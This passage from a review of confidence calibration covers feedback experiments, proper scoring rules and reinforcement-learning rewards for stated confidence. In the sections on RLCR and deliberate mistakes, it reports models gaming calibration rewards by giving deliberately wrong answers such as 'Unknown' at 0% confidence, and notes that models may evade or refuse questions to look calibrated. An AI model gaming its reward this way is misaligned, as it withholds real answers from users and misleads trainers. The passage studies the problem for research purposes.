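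Performance feedback had much the same effect on Stone and Opel's students, who became less overconfident but no better at telling their correct answers from their incorrect ones. A student who only learns to say 75% instead of 90% is applying a correction that keeps their answers in the same order of confidence, so their AUROC should stay the same. Like the students' shift, a correction fitted to hard questions will tend to produce underconfidence on easy ones.

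But a person who sees their calibration graph could also think harder about which of their 90% answers deserve that confidence. A fitted curve can't do this, but a model given its own record in the prompt might, because its input includes both the record and the question when it produces each new confidence.

### Nine outcomes in a row

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested a very simple form of feedback, keeping the results of the jobs a model had accepted in its prompt. They offered each model nine programming jobs in a row. Before each job, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it earned $1 for succeeding or lost $1 for failing. They chose the jobs so that each model could do about half of them, and ran 512 such sequences.

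Some models, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, became less overconfident, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. After eight jobs, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above 50%. AUROC rose slightly for most models and fell for several smaller ones. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half the jobs, and its profits rose, but its AUROC did not improve. Barkan and colleagues attribute the higher profits mainly to models accepting fewer jobs, rather than picking better ones. This closely resembles the confidence shift in people.

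The models learned the results only of jobs they accepted, so they got less feedback than it seems. The researchers also switched off hidden reasoning in models that have it, so that these models couldn't solve the task before stating their confidence.

Feedback in a prompt can also make a model's confidence misleading. In a recognition-memory experiment in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), feedback reversed the link between confidence and accuracy in at least some conditions, so that more confident answers were more likely to be wrong.

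### REHEARSE

*REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave models something much closer to a calibration report. The model first plays a game of 50 four-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, such as those about what happens if you swallow watermelon seeds. It answers each question with a confidence between 25% and 99% and receives a score from a logarithmic rule. A right answer at 90% gains 55 points and a wrong one loses 87.

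A program then writes a record of the game that lists the model's chosen letter, its confidence, the correct letter and the score for each round. The record also gives the running accuracy and mean confidence, with a verdict such as "You are currently overconfident". In one game, Llama-3.1-8B answered 65% of the questions correctly with a mean confidence of 83%. The sample record contains the letters but not the text of the questions, so the model can hardly learn any facts from it.

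Finally, the whole record precedes every new question, along with an instruction to study it and adjust. The full method also includes an instruction to think step by step before answering.

Fang and colleagues tested four models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B, gpt-oss-20B and o3-mini. The test questions came from MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), TriviaQA (trivia) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The table gives the averages over all models and benchmarks.

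| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.641 |
| Record alone | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.288 | 0.658 |
| Reasoning alone | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.176 | 0.692 |
| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.166 | 0.677 |

Step-by-step reasoning accounted for most of the improvement. Reasoning alone lowered ECE by 0.145, compared with 0.181 for the full method. The record made a small contribution, lowering ECE by 0.032 without reasoning and by 0.036 with it.

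Much of the improvement from reasoning came from better answers. With neither reasoning nor the record, Llama got 13% of the school mathematics problems right and had an ECE of 0.833. With reasoning alone, it got 85% right and its ECE fell to 0.133, largely because high confidence had become appropriate. With the record alone, it got 12% right and its ECE was 0.770, which makes sense because a record of being right 65% of the time on trivia gives a model no reason to expect 12% on mathematics.

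The record alone raised AUROC for the two models whose confidence was barely better than chance, from 0.565 to 0.606 for Llama and from 0.558 to 0.651 for Gemma. It lowered AUROC from 0.720 to 0.684 for o3-mini and from 0.721 to 0.692 for gpt-oss. So a record in the prompt, unlike a fitted curve, can improve or worsen how a model's confidence ranks its answers.

Fang and colleagues argue that reasoning lets a model use its record to adjust its confidence on each question. If so, reasoning combined with the record should discriminate better than reasoning alone. On average, the combination did slightly worse (0.677 against 0.692), although accuracy was almost the same. The difference is small compared with the variation between runs, but it doesn't support their argument.

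The study also leaves out two useful comparisons. One is simply warning the model that it tends to be overconfident, which might work as well as showing it 50 rounds of results. The other is fitting a temperature to the same 50 answers. Fang and colleagues excluded such corrections because they need labelled data, but the game needs labelled questions too.

### How many labelled answers a model needs

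Fang and colleagues also tested games of different lengths on two models and two benchmarks. Ten rounds did about as well as 50 or 100 in three of the four combinations. For Llama on MMLU-Pro, ECE was 0.324 after 10 rounds, 0.329 after 50 and 0.382 after 100. Only Gemma on school mathematics clearly gained from a longer game, where ECE fell from 0.055 after 10 rounds to 0.014 after 50.

The improvement some models show after ten rounds of feedback looks like Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's finding that most of people's improvement came from one report on 200 answers. But the margin of error for a model's accuracy on ten questions is about 30 percentage points, so these models are probably responding to the general message that they are overconfident rather than to a precise estimate of how much.

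Training a model to state its confidence takes more labels than putting examples in its prompt. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to do this on about 10,000 arithmetic questions. The target for each question was the share of questions of that type that GPT-3 got right, so every example gave the model feedback on its past accuracy. When the examples were in the prompt instead, 50 were enough to make GPT-3 almost as well calibrated as the fine-tuned version.

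Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, used right-or-wrong labels on the answers of Llama 2 and Mistral models. Training on about 1,000 labelled answers beat methods that used no training, and was almost as good as training on 20,000. The benefit of further examples shrank after about 5,000. Both ECE and AUROC improved. A strictly increasing correction to the confidence scores could not have improved AUROC, because it keeps the scores in the same order.

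But the models may not have learned to monitor themselves. Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with unrelated wrong ones but kept the original labels, so a model could learn only which questions models tend to get wrong. It still did surprisingly well, though clearly worse than with the real answers. After training, Mistral 7B was also better at predicting Llama 2's mistakes than Llama 2 was.

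More recent work shows why 1,000 labels can be so effective. Ni and colleagues first had a model answer each of 560,000 questions 20 times and trained it to predict how much its answers would agree, which requires no labels. They then trained it on 1,000 labeled questions. They read the model's confidence from an extra output added to it, before it wrote an answer, rather than from its words.

For Qwen2.5-7B, on question sets like those in training, average AUROC was 0.71 after the first stage alone, 0.73 with 1,000 labels alone and 0.84 with both. Ni and colleagues reached 0.86 with all 560,000 labels. ECE was 0.13 after the first stage alone, 0.15 with the 1,000 labels alone and 0.05 with both. Ni and colleagues think that a model given only a few labels mostly learns its average accuracy, much as people seem to do from their first report.

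In the two-stage method, AUROC on one set of questions that require combining several facts rose from 0.54 after the first stage to 0.82 after the second. Rescaling the model's existing confidence cannot change how it ranks its answers, so the model must have learned something new from the labels about which of its answers were wrong.

What a model learns from this feedback may not apply widely. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Early in training, the models' confidence came to reflect how consistent their answers were, and this carried over to other question sets. Their confidence came to track their actual accuracy only later, and only on questions close to the training data. Yax and Oudeyer conclude that such training may not teach models a general ability to recognize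 their confident errors. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its consistency doesn't reveal the error, so it needs labels from that subject to learn that it is often wrong there.

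## Scoring rules and how people respond to them

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Fang and colleagues used one to give language models points in a quiz game, and economists use scoring rules to decide how much to pay people for stating their beliefs. A rule is proper if honest reports get the best expected score.

### Why honesty gets the best expected score

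Suppose someone believes that their answer has a probability p of being right, and reports a confidence of q. The Brier penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The report affects the expected penalty only through (q − p)², which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Any report that makes q differ from p therefore increases the expected penalty.

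The logarithmic rule gives a penalty of −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The expected penalty is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its slope as q changes is:

−p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (q − p) / (q(1 − q))

The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the honest report, q = p, again gives the lowest penalty.

Both rules are proper, but they treat extreme confidence very differently:

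| Confidence | Brier, right | Brier, wrong | Logarithmic, right | Logarithmic, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |

The Brier penalty can never exceed 1, so a wrong answer at 99% confidence is penalized only a little more than one at 90%. The logarithmic penalty for a wrong answer doubles from 90% to 99% and is infinite at 100%. If someone says 99% when their real chance of being right is 90%, their expected Brier penalty rises by 9% and their expected logarithmic penalty by 44%. But under the logarithmic rule, one confident mistake can outweigh a long run of good answers. Fang and colleagues capped confidence at 99% in their game, where a wrong answer at the cap still lost 187 points and a right one gained only 60.

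### A symmetric rule rewards exaggeration

It may seem fairer to add f(q) points for a right answer and take away the same number for a wrong one, where f(q) rises with confidence. The expected score is then:

p f(q) − (1 − p) f(q) = (2p − 1) f(q)

If p is above 50%, the expected score rises with q, so the best report is the highest one allowed. If p is below 50%, the best report is the lowest one allowed. The rule is not proper, because the person's belief determines only which extreme is best.

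Fang and colleagues mistakenly describe a rule of this kind as strictly proper. On four-choice questions, it adds q − 0.25 to the score for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. Someone who is 60% sure expects to gain 0.07 points by saying so and 0.15 by claiming 99%. Someone who is 40% sure does best by claiming 25%. The mistake doesn't affect the results of their main experiments, which used the logarithmic rule.

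### Why people might not follow a proper rule

A proper scoring rule only guarantees that honesty gives the best score on average, and people may also care about how much their score varies. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, paid people using a version of the Brier score. Someone who reported an 80% chance of an event received 9,600 points if it happened and 3,600 if it did not. Someone who reported 50% received 7,500 either way. For a person who believes the chance is 80%, reporting 80% earns 8,400 points on average, but a person who dislikes risk might prefer the certain 7,500, or compromise by reporting 70%.

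The compromise report of 70% earns 8,300 points on average, only about 1% less than an honest report. The expected Brier score always changes little near the best report, because the expected loss from misreporting is the square of the difference between the report and the belief. A person therefore gains little from working out exactly what they believe, and even a weak preference for a safer report can outweigh the lost points.

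The binarized scoring rule removes the first problem in theory. Hossain and Okui (2009) explain in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* that a better score raises a person's chance of winning a fixed prize, instead of the amount of money they receive. In the usual version, the chance of winning is 1 minus the person's Brier penalty. Since they either win the prize or don't, even people who dislike risk should want the highest overall chance of winning. But to see that honest reporting gives them that chance, they have to combine two chances of winning, one for each outcome of the event they are forecasting, and they may get this wrong.

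### Does it help to tell people the incentives?

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule, with a prize of $8, on students at the University of Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, the computer picked a red or a blue urn, and students stated the chance that it was red. The researchers had told them this chance, such as 3 in 10, so an honest student only had to repeat it.

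The researchers told every student that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning. The groups, of about 60 students each, differed in what else they learned about the payments. The table shows how often students reported something other than the probability they had been given.

| What students learned about the payments | All rounds | True chance 50% | True chance 20%, 30%, 70% or 80% |
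|---|---|---|---|
| Only that accuracy pays | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |
| Also how the computer picks winners, in words | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| Also the chances of winning for every report | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator to combine them | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |

Full information about the incentives nearly doubled the rate of false reports. The average false report in the full-information group was 17 points from the truth, and false reports tended to err towards 50%.

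Someone who knows the chance is 80% but reports 70% lowers their overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, an expected loss of 8 cents. But if the less likely urn comes up, their chance of winning is 51% instead of 36%. Some students wrote that they stayed near 50% because this gave them a 75% chance of winning whichever urn came up. Danz and colleagues measured students' attitudes to risk separately and found that they did not predict who misreported.

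Danz and colleagues estimate that, when the true chance was not 50%, about 38% of the false reports would have occurred even if students had no information about the payments. They attribute roughly 25% to students failing to combine the chances, and the remaining 37% to some other feature of the incentives. The 25% estimate is uncertain because the calculator's effect was only borderline significant.

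In a separate test, 162 people chose between the same pairs of chances, with no mention of beliefs. When the chance of red was 20%, 51% chose a pair nearer the middle than the best one, and another 20% chose a more extreme pair. So confusion about how to state a probability was not the whole problem. The ordinary quadratic rule, which pays in money, had a similar weakness. When people were given information about its incentives, 39% of their reports were false, compared with 26% when they were not.

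Repeating a given probability is much easier than judging one's own knowledge, but Danz and colleagues found a similar distortion when people judged their own performance. They asked people how likely they were to have come first in a group of four at adding numbers. Among people who weren't given details of the incentives, men were 15 points more confident than women who had performed equally well. Among those who were, the gap was 4 points and no longer significant, mainly because men's reports moved towards the middle. A researcher who gave everyone the details could have concluded that men and women were equally confident.

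Other experiments raise doubts about how general the effect is. The economists Healy and Kagel had people answer in teams of two and searched their chats for their true beliefs and any attempts to manipulate the payments. On easy questions, they found very little misreporting under the binarized rule, in sharp contrast to Danz and colleagues. In *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, when people were given probabilities to report, those paid a flat fee were as accurate on average as those paid by the binarized rule or another incentive method. When people stated their own beliefs, the flat-fee group answered exactly 50% more often than the other groups, the opposite of what we would expect if incentives always pushed people towards the middle.

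Incentives seem to make reporting beliefs more effortful. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found that two incentive methods were more mentally demanding than just asking people. But Danz and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which paid reports were better than unpaid ones, so their own results aren't a reason to abandon payment. They suggest asking for less precise answers, such as whether a belief is above a given threshold, because the incentives can then be simpler and stronger.

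### Correcting for attitudes to risk

Researchers can also let people misreport and correct the numbers afterwards. Sonnemans and Offerman told 21 people that honest reports were in their best interest, then had them watch series of coin tosses and judge whether each coin was fair or tended to repeat its last result. Each person then chose between gambles that had the same payments as the possible reports, but with known probabilities. If someone facing a known 80% chance chose the gamble that matched a report of 70%, the researchers took that person's reports of 70% in the coin task to mean 80%.

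The corrections made little difference. Among the 18 people whose choices were consistent enough to use, the average report was 60.8% before correction and 60.3% after, and individual reports moved by an average of 3.6 points. People had apparently reported their beliefs honestly, but those beliefs were too high on average, since the correct average was 45.9%. A payment rule can encourage people to reveal their beliefs without making those beliefs more accurate.

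In their second experiment, Sonnemans and Offerman asked people to estimate how much of a wheel was blue and let them request up to 20 spins to improve their estimates. They detected no difference in effort or in the quality of the estimates between people paid a flat fee and people paid by the quadratic rule.

Correcting for risk attitudes matters much more when researchers infer confidence from bets. In *How do risk attitudes affect measured confidence?*, Murad, Sefton and Starmer (2014) asked people which of two cities was larger, then offered them choices between a sure sum and £10 if their answer was right. Risk attitudes can affect these choices, just as they can affect answers under a scoring rule. Without a correction, the bets implied that people were underconfident by 21.2 points. Nearly half of them seemed to have less than 50% confidence on average, which makes little sense with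 two options.

After Murad and colleagues adjusted for how each person handled ordinary gambles, underconfidence fell to 8.6 points. A separate group that simply stated its confidence, without payment for accuracy, was underconfident by 2.7 points overall, because overconfidence on hard questions partly offset underconfidence on easy ones. The average size of the error on each question, ignoring direction, was similar for the adjusted bets (10.2 points) and the unpaid statements (11.6 points).

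More elaborate payment methods may not be worth the trouble. *Belief elicitation* compared five of them in a simple two-player game and found no differences, even though the methods differed in how far they allowed for attitudes to risk. Simply telling people that honesty pays is a reasonable starting point, since nearly four in five reports were truthful when Danz and colleagues' students had little other information. But every group in that experiment was told this, so we can't tell how much of the honesty was due to it.

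### Scores as feedback

In all these experiments, the rule gives people an incentive to report a belief they already hold. Trainers can also show people their scores to help them learn to form better-calibrated beliefs, but a rule that works well as an incentive can be nearly useless for this kind of teaching.

Suppose two people are each right 75% of the time, but one always says 90% and the other 60%. The first should lower their confidence by 15 points and the second should raise theirs by 15. Both get an average Brier score of 0.21, so neither can tell from the score alone which way to adjust.

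Small improvements are also hard to notice. If someone's answers are right 80% of the time, saying 80% instead of 70% improves their Brier score by 0.01 on average. On a single answer, the change improves the score by 0.05 if the answer is right and worsens it by 0.15 if it is wrong. It would take about 250 answers for the average gain to reach twice its standard error.

Seeing their scores can even lead people to misreport more often. Danz and colleagues gave another group of students no details of the payments at first, but showed them after each round what chance of winning their reports had given them. The share of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Danz and colleagues see this as more evidence of a pull towards 50%, but when the true probability wasn't 50%, more than half of the increase came from reports that were too extreme. One possible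 reason is that exaggeration usually looks good in hindsight. When the true chance is 80%, a report of 100% would have given a higher chance of winning in four rounds out of five.

In credence games, such as the Credence Calibration Game that Andrew Critch published in 2015, players answer questions, state their confidence and receive points from a proper scoring rule. Martin and Mandel's unsuccessful training had the same basic elements. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's successful training also included a Brier score, but the score may have contributed little compared with the calibration graph and the discussion.

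When Fang and colleagues replaced the logarithmic rule in the models' game with the improper symmetric rule, average ECE changed by just 0.011, which is within the normal variation between runs. The symmetric rule's incentive to exaggerate had no effect because the models could already read their accuracy and mean confidence in the record of the game, and nothing rewarded them for scoring more points.

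### When the rule trains the model

Reinforcement learning lets a scoring rule shape a model's reports much more directly than it shapes a person's. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) reward a model for a right answer and subtract a Brier penalty on its stated confidence. Training on this reward changes how the model states its confidence, so the model doesn't need to understand the rule or believe that honest reporting earns the best score.

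The human difficulties therefore apply only partly to language models. Training aims to maximize average reward, so a report that only reduces the variation in reward has no advantage. The Brier score is still flat, but this mainly means that small errors in confidence provide a weak training signal, which developers can offset with thousands of answers.

An improper rule is probably more dangerous for a model than for a person. People who know little about their payments may report honestly because a researcher asked them to, even if exaggeration would pay better. Training on the symmetric rule would push a model towards the highest or lowest confidence allowed, even if it was instructed to report honest probabilities.

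## Scoring rules as rewards in training language models

Developers who train language models to reason usually reward only correct answers, without using a scoring rule. A right answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0, whatever confidence the model states. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore gets 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" gets 0, so any guess that could be right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. The reward also creates no incentive to indicate that an answer is a guess, because stating 100% confidence gets the same reward as stating 10%.

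Models trained with a correctness-only reward tend to state close to 100% confidence in everything. Damani and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two passages. The model then got 63% of the test questions right and had an ECE of 0.37, the same as if it had claimed certainty every time. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its stated confidence gave no information about which answers were right. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model after training on mathematics, with an accuracy of 78.9%, an ECE of 0.211 and an AUROC of 0.50.

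ECE can still fall during this training. Damani and colleagues' model started with an accuracy of 40% and an ECE of 0.53. Its confidence was already very high, and training lowered ECE only by making more of its answers correct. On six other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average confidence of another model, Qwen3-8B, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training that rewarded only correctness. The paper explains this by showing that a model can earn the maximum reward by putting all its probability on a single correct response. But spreading the probability over several correct responses would earn just as much, so the argument shows only that the reward allows the model to become too sure, not that it forces it to.

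### The RLCR reward

Damani and colleagues call their alternative RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer and a confidence q. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

z − (q − z)²

At 80% confidence, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one loses 0.64. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the correctness part earns p on average. The expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is:

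p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

For an answer with probability p of being right, the best stated confidence is q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's real chance of being right, which is the theorem behind RLCR.

The logarithmic penalty is also proper, but combining it with a reward for correctness can give a model more for a deliberately wrong answer than for a real attempt. A calibrated answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 for correctness on average and loses 0.693, for a total of −0.193. An answer that is sure to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0. The table shows what calibrated answers earn on average under several rewards.

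| Reward | Sure to be wrong | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Correctness minus the Brier penalty (RLCR) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 0 | −0.08 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Correctness minus the logarithmic penalty | 0 | −0.23 | −0.19 | 0.57 |
| The Brier penalty alone | 0 | −0.09 | −0.25 | −0.09 |

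With the logarithmic penalty, a deliberate mistake has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below about 65%. Increasing the reward for correctness lowers this threshold but can't remove it. Even if a right answer earned 5 points, a deliberate mistake would still have the higher expected reward on questions where the model had less than about a 1.8% chance of success. Damani and colleagues conclude that the penalty must be bounded, meaning it can't grow without limit.

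Even a bounded penalty can be large enough to favor wrong answers. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that if the Brier penalty is doubled, a wrong answer given with zero confidence has a higher expected reward than an answer with less than a 50% chance of being right. They also prove that a proper reward avoids this problem only if a right answer gets at least as much reward as a wrong one when both are given at the lowest confidence. RLCR only just meets this condition, because both get 0.

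*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a paper on models that use tools, objects to this tie and proposes a reward of at least 1 for every right answer and at most 0 for every wrong one. The tie doesn't let a model gain by making mistakes, but the incentive to improve is weak on very hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 1% to 5% adds 0.04 to the average correctness-only reward but only 0.0024 to the average RLCR reward.

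### Deliberate mistakes in practice

Damani and colleagues tested the logarithmic penalty on a small guessing game in which the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicted the next. The model could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence, and after training it did so almost every time, with zero accuracy and perfect calibration. With the Brier penalty, its accuracy was 34.4% and its ECE was 0.02. Training on the Brier penalty without a reward for correctness also reduced accuracy to zero on real questions.

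On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version of RLCR had an accuracy of 59.5%, against 62.1% for the ordinary version, and showed no sign of deliberate mistakes. Tan and colleagues did find deliberate mistakes on real questions, using the smaller Qwen2.5-3B and a version of HotpotQA with some of the passages missing. A correctness-only reward gave accuracies of 63% on easy questions and 21% on hard ones. Accuracies were 53% and 10% with the doubled Brier penalty, and 20% and 2% with the logarithmic penalty. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, both penalties drove accuracy to practically zero. The model sometimes wrote only "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

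The theory doesn't fully predict when this happens. On the hardest problems in another mathematics set, a model rewarded only for correctness reached 32% accuracy, well below the 50% threshold, and doubling the Brier penalty made almost no difference. Tan and colleagues also found that a logarithmic penalty about a fifth of the usual size caused no deliberate mistakes. In theory, a penalty of that size is safe as long as the model cannot state a confidence below about 0.5%.

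Rewards that pass the test can still push a model's errors in one direction. Tan and colleagues designed some that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence and others that do the reverse, and the models' errors were mostly in the intended direction. The reward that penalized overconfidence most harshly reduced accuracy on the easier of the difficult mathematics problems from 53% to 33%.

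### What RLCR changed

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one of the two relevant passages from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. The model reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of what might be wrong, and gave a confidence between 0 and 1. The table compares this model with the untrained model, the correctness-only model, and a classifier, which is a second language model trained to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right.

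| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other accuracy | Other ECE | Other AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The "other" columns are averages over six datasets of trivia, mathematics, science and common-sense questions. An ECE of 0.21 is still large, but it is less than half the correctness-only model's ECE.

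RLCR did more than lower confidence uniformly, since AUROC rose on both kinds of test. The HotpotQA test questions also came with both relevant passages, while most training questions did not. A model that had only learned its average accuracy during training would probably have been underconfident on the test questions. Information that separates right answers from wrong ones may have been present in the model without RLCR, because the correctness-only model's token probabilities for its answers had an AUROC of 0.72.

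Most of the gain in calibration came from the reward rather than from the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Adding an analysis to the model trained only for correctness left its ECE at 0.34.

Two alternatives did worse. One kept the correctness-only model's answers unchanged and used the Brier penalty to train only the analysis and the confidence. ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, so the model had mostly learned how high its confidence should be overall. People often learn the same thing from a calibration report. The other alternative gave half a point for "I don't know", which teaches a model only whether its chance of being correct is above or below 50%. Its ECE was 0.31.

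The results were weaker in some other models. In OLMo-2-7B, ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09 with RLCR and 0.38 with a correctness-only reward, but AUROC was 0.58. In Qwen3-8B, ECE was 0.23 with RLCR and 0.36 with the correctness-only reward, and AUROC was again 0.58.

On mathematics, RLCR matched the accuracy of correctness-only training, at about 73%, and reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. Damani and colleagues also tried first teaching the model to imitate 500 analyses by a stronger model. This improved AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78 but lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

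### A supervised version

A scoring rule can also train confidence without reinforcement learning. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, have a model answer a question and mark the answer right or wrong. They then read the probability that the model assigns to each possible confidence from 0 to 100 and calculate the average Brier penalty over all of them. If πᵢ is the probability of stating i%, the loss is:

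Σ πᵢ (z − i/100)²

Suppose the answer is wrong, and the model had a 70% chance of stating 90% confidence and a 30% chance of stating 20%. The loss is the expected squared error, 0.7 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 0.2² = 0.579. Training lowers it by making the model more likely to state 20% and less likely to state 90%. Li and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when the model always states the number closest to its real chance of being right.

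The loss trains only the model's choice of confidence after its answer is fixed, so the model gains nothing by making deliberate mistakes. It also doesn't train the model to answer better. The method needs 2,000 questions with one response each, and training took four minutes on four GPUs.

Across five datasets, training with this loss reduced average ECE from 0.277 to 0.108 for a Llama model and from 0.439 to 0.188 for a Ministral model. Qwen2.5-7B improved less, from 0.378 to 0.287. Average AUROC rose for all three models, to between 0.67 and 0.69. Li and colleagues also trained Llama to rate GPT-4o's answers, and its ratings had a lower ECE than GPT-4o's own (0.097 against 0.164) and a slightly higher AUROC. Part of what a model learns from this loss must therefore be how to recognize doubtful answers in general, rather than how to monitor itself.

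### Confidence values that a model never tries

In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the responses it produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that, before any calibration training, three models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. If a model almost never gives a confidence of 40%, training has almost no chance to reinforce that answer, even when it would earn a higher reward.

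Wang and colleagues show that the push towards a confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it:

push towards value i = πᵢ (uᵢ − J)

Here uᵢ is the average reward for stating value i, and J is the average reward over everything the model states. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of being right, but states 95% in 98 responses out of 100 and 40% in the other two. The push towards 40% is about 0.006. If the model stated the two values equally often, the push would be 0.076, about 13 times as large. Even with 32 responses to each question, as in Damani and colleagues' training, none of the responses would state 40% about half the time.

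ConfTuner doesn't depend on which confidence values happen to be sampled, because its loss covers every value at each step. But the loss has the same kind of gradient, so rare values still receive only small updates. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) treats confidence as a number that training can adjust directly, so the model doesn't have to choose among values. It uses reinforcement learning only for the text of the answer and the analysis.

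When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell during training but AUROC did not rise. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower, which resembles the hard-easy effect in people. Even so, the model's average AUROC over all eight mathematics tests was 0.82, compared with 0.72 before training.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times. The target confidence for a response is halfway between the share of right answers to that question and the response's own result (1 or 0). If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average target is still 60%. They then select the same number of responses for each target value, so that the model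 trains on the full range of confidence levels. It learns confidence from all the selected responses but reasoning only from the correct ones.

Starting reinforcement learning from CalibSFT improved ECE and AUROC for all five methods tested, without reducing average accuracy. For RLCR, ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects, while AUROC rose by 0.04 and 0.02, respectively. Without reinforcement learning, CalibSFT nearly halved ECE on the other subjects but reduced AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61.

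### Shared credit

RLCR gives each response a single reward. The usual algorithm compares this reward with the average for all responses sampled for the same question, then makes every token in the response more likely if the reward is above average and less likely if it is below. Suppose a model answers a question four times. Two answers are right with 90% confidence, one is wrong with 90% confidence, and one is wrong with 10% confidence. The rewards are 0.99, 0.99, −0.81 and −0.01, with an average of 0.29. The last response is below average, so training makes its "10%" less likely, even though low confidence was appropriate for a wrong answer.

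These errors make learning noisier, but they average out over many responses because a wrong answer at 90% confidence gets a much stronger push in the same direction. Ma and colleagues argue that there is also a more basic conflict. If right answers tend to have higher confidence and the model is overconfident, changes that raise accuracy also raise confidence, while calibration requires lowering it.

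One method uses separate rewards, so that correctness trains only the reasoning and answer, and calibration trains only the stated confidence. On five mathematics tests, average accuracy was 60.8% and expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.128. With the rewards combined, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) also separates the rewards, but warns against training accuracy first and confidence afterwards, because the model may then improve its calibration by refusing or evading questions.

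The evidence that RLCR itself reduces accuracy is mixed. Ma and colleagues report a drop from 40.0% to 32.8% on AIME 2024, but that competition has only 30 problems. Across all five tests, RLCR scored 0.9 points lower than a model rewarded only for correctness that also had to state its confidence. The difference was similar in Damani and colleagues' experiment and smaller in Finlay and colleagues', while RLCR was slightly ahead in Wang and colleagues' mathematics tests.

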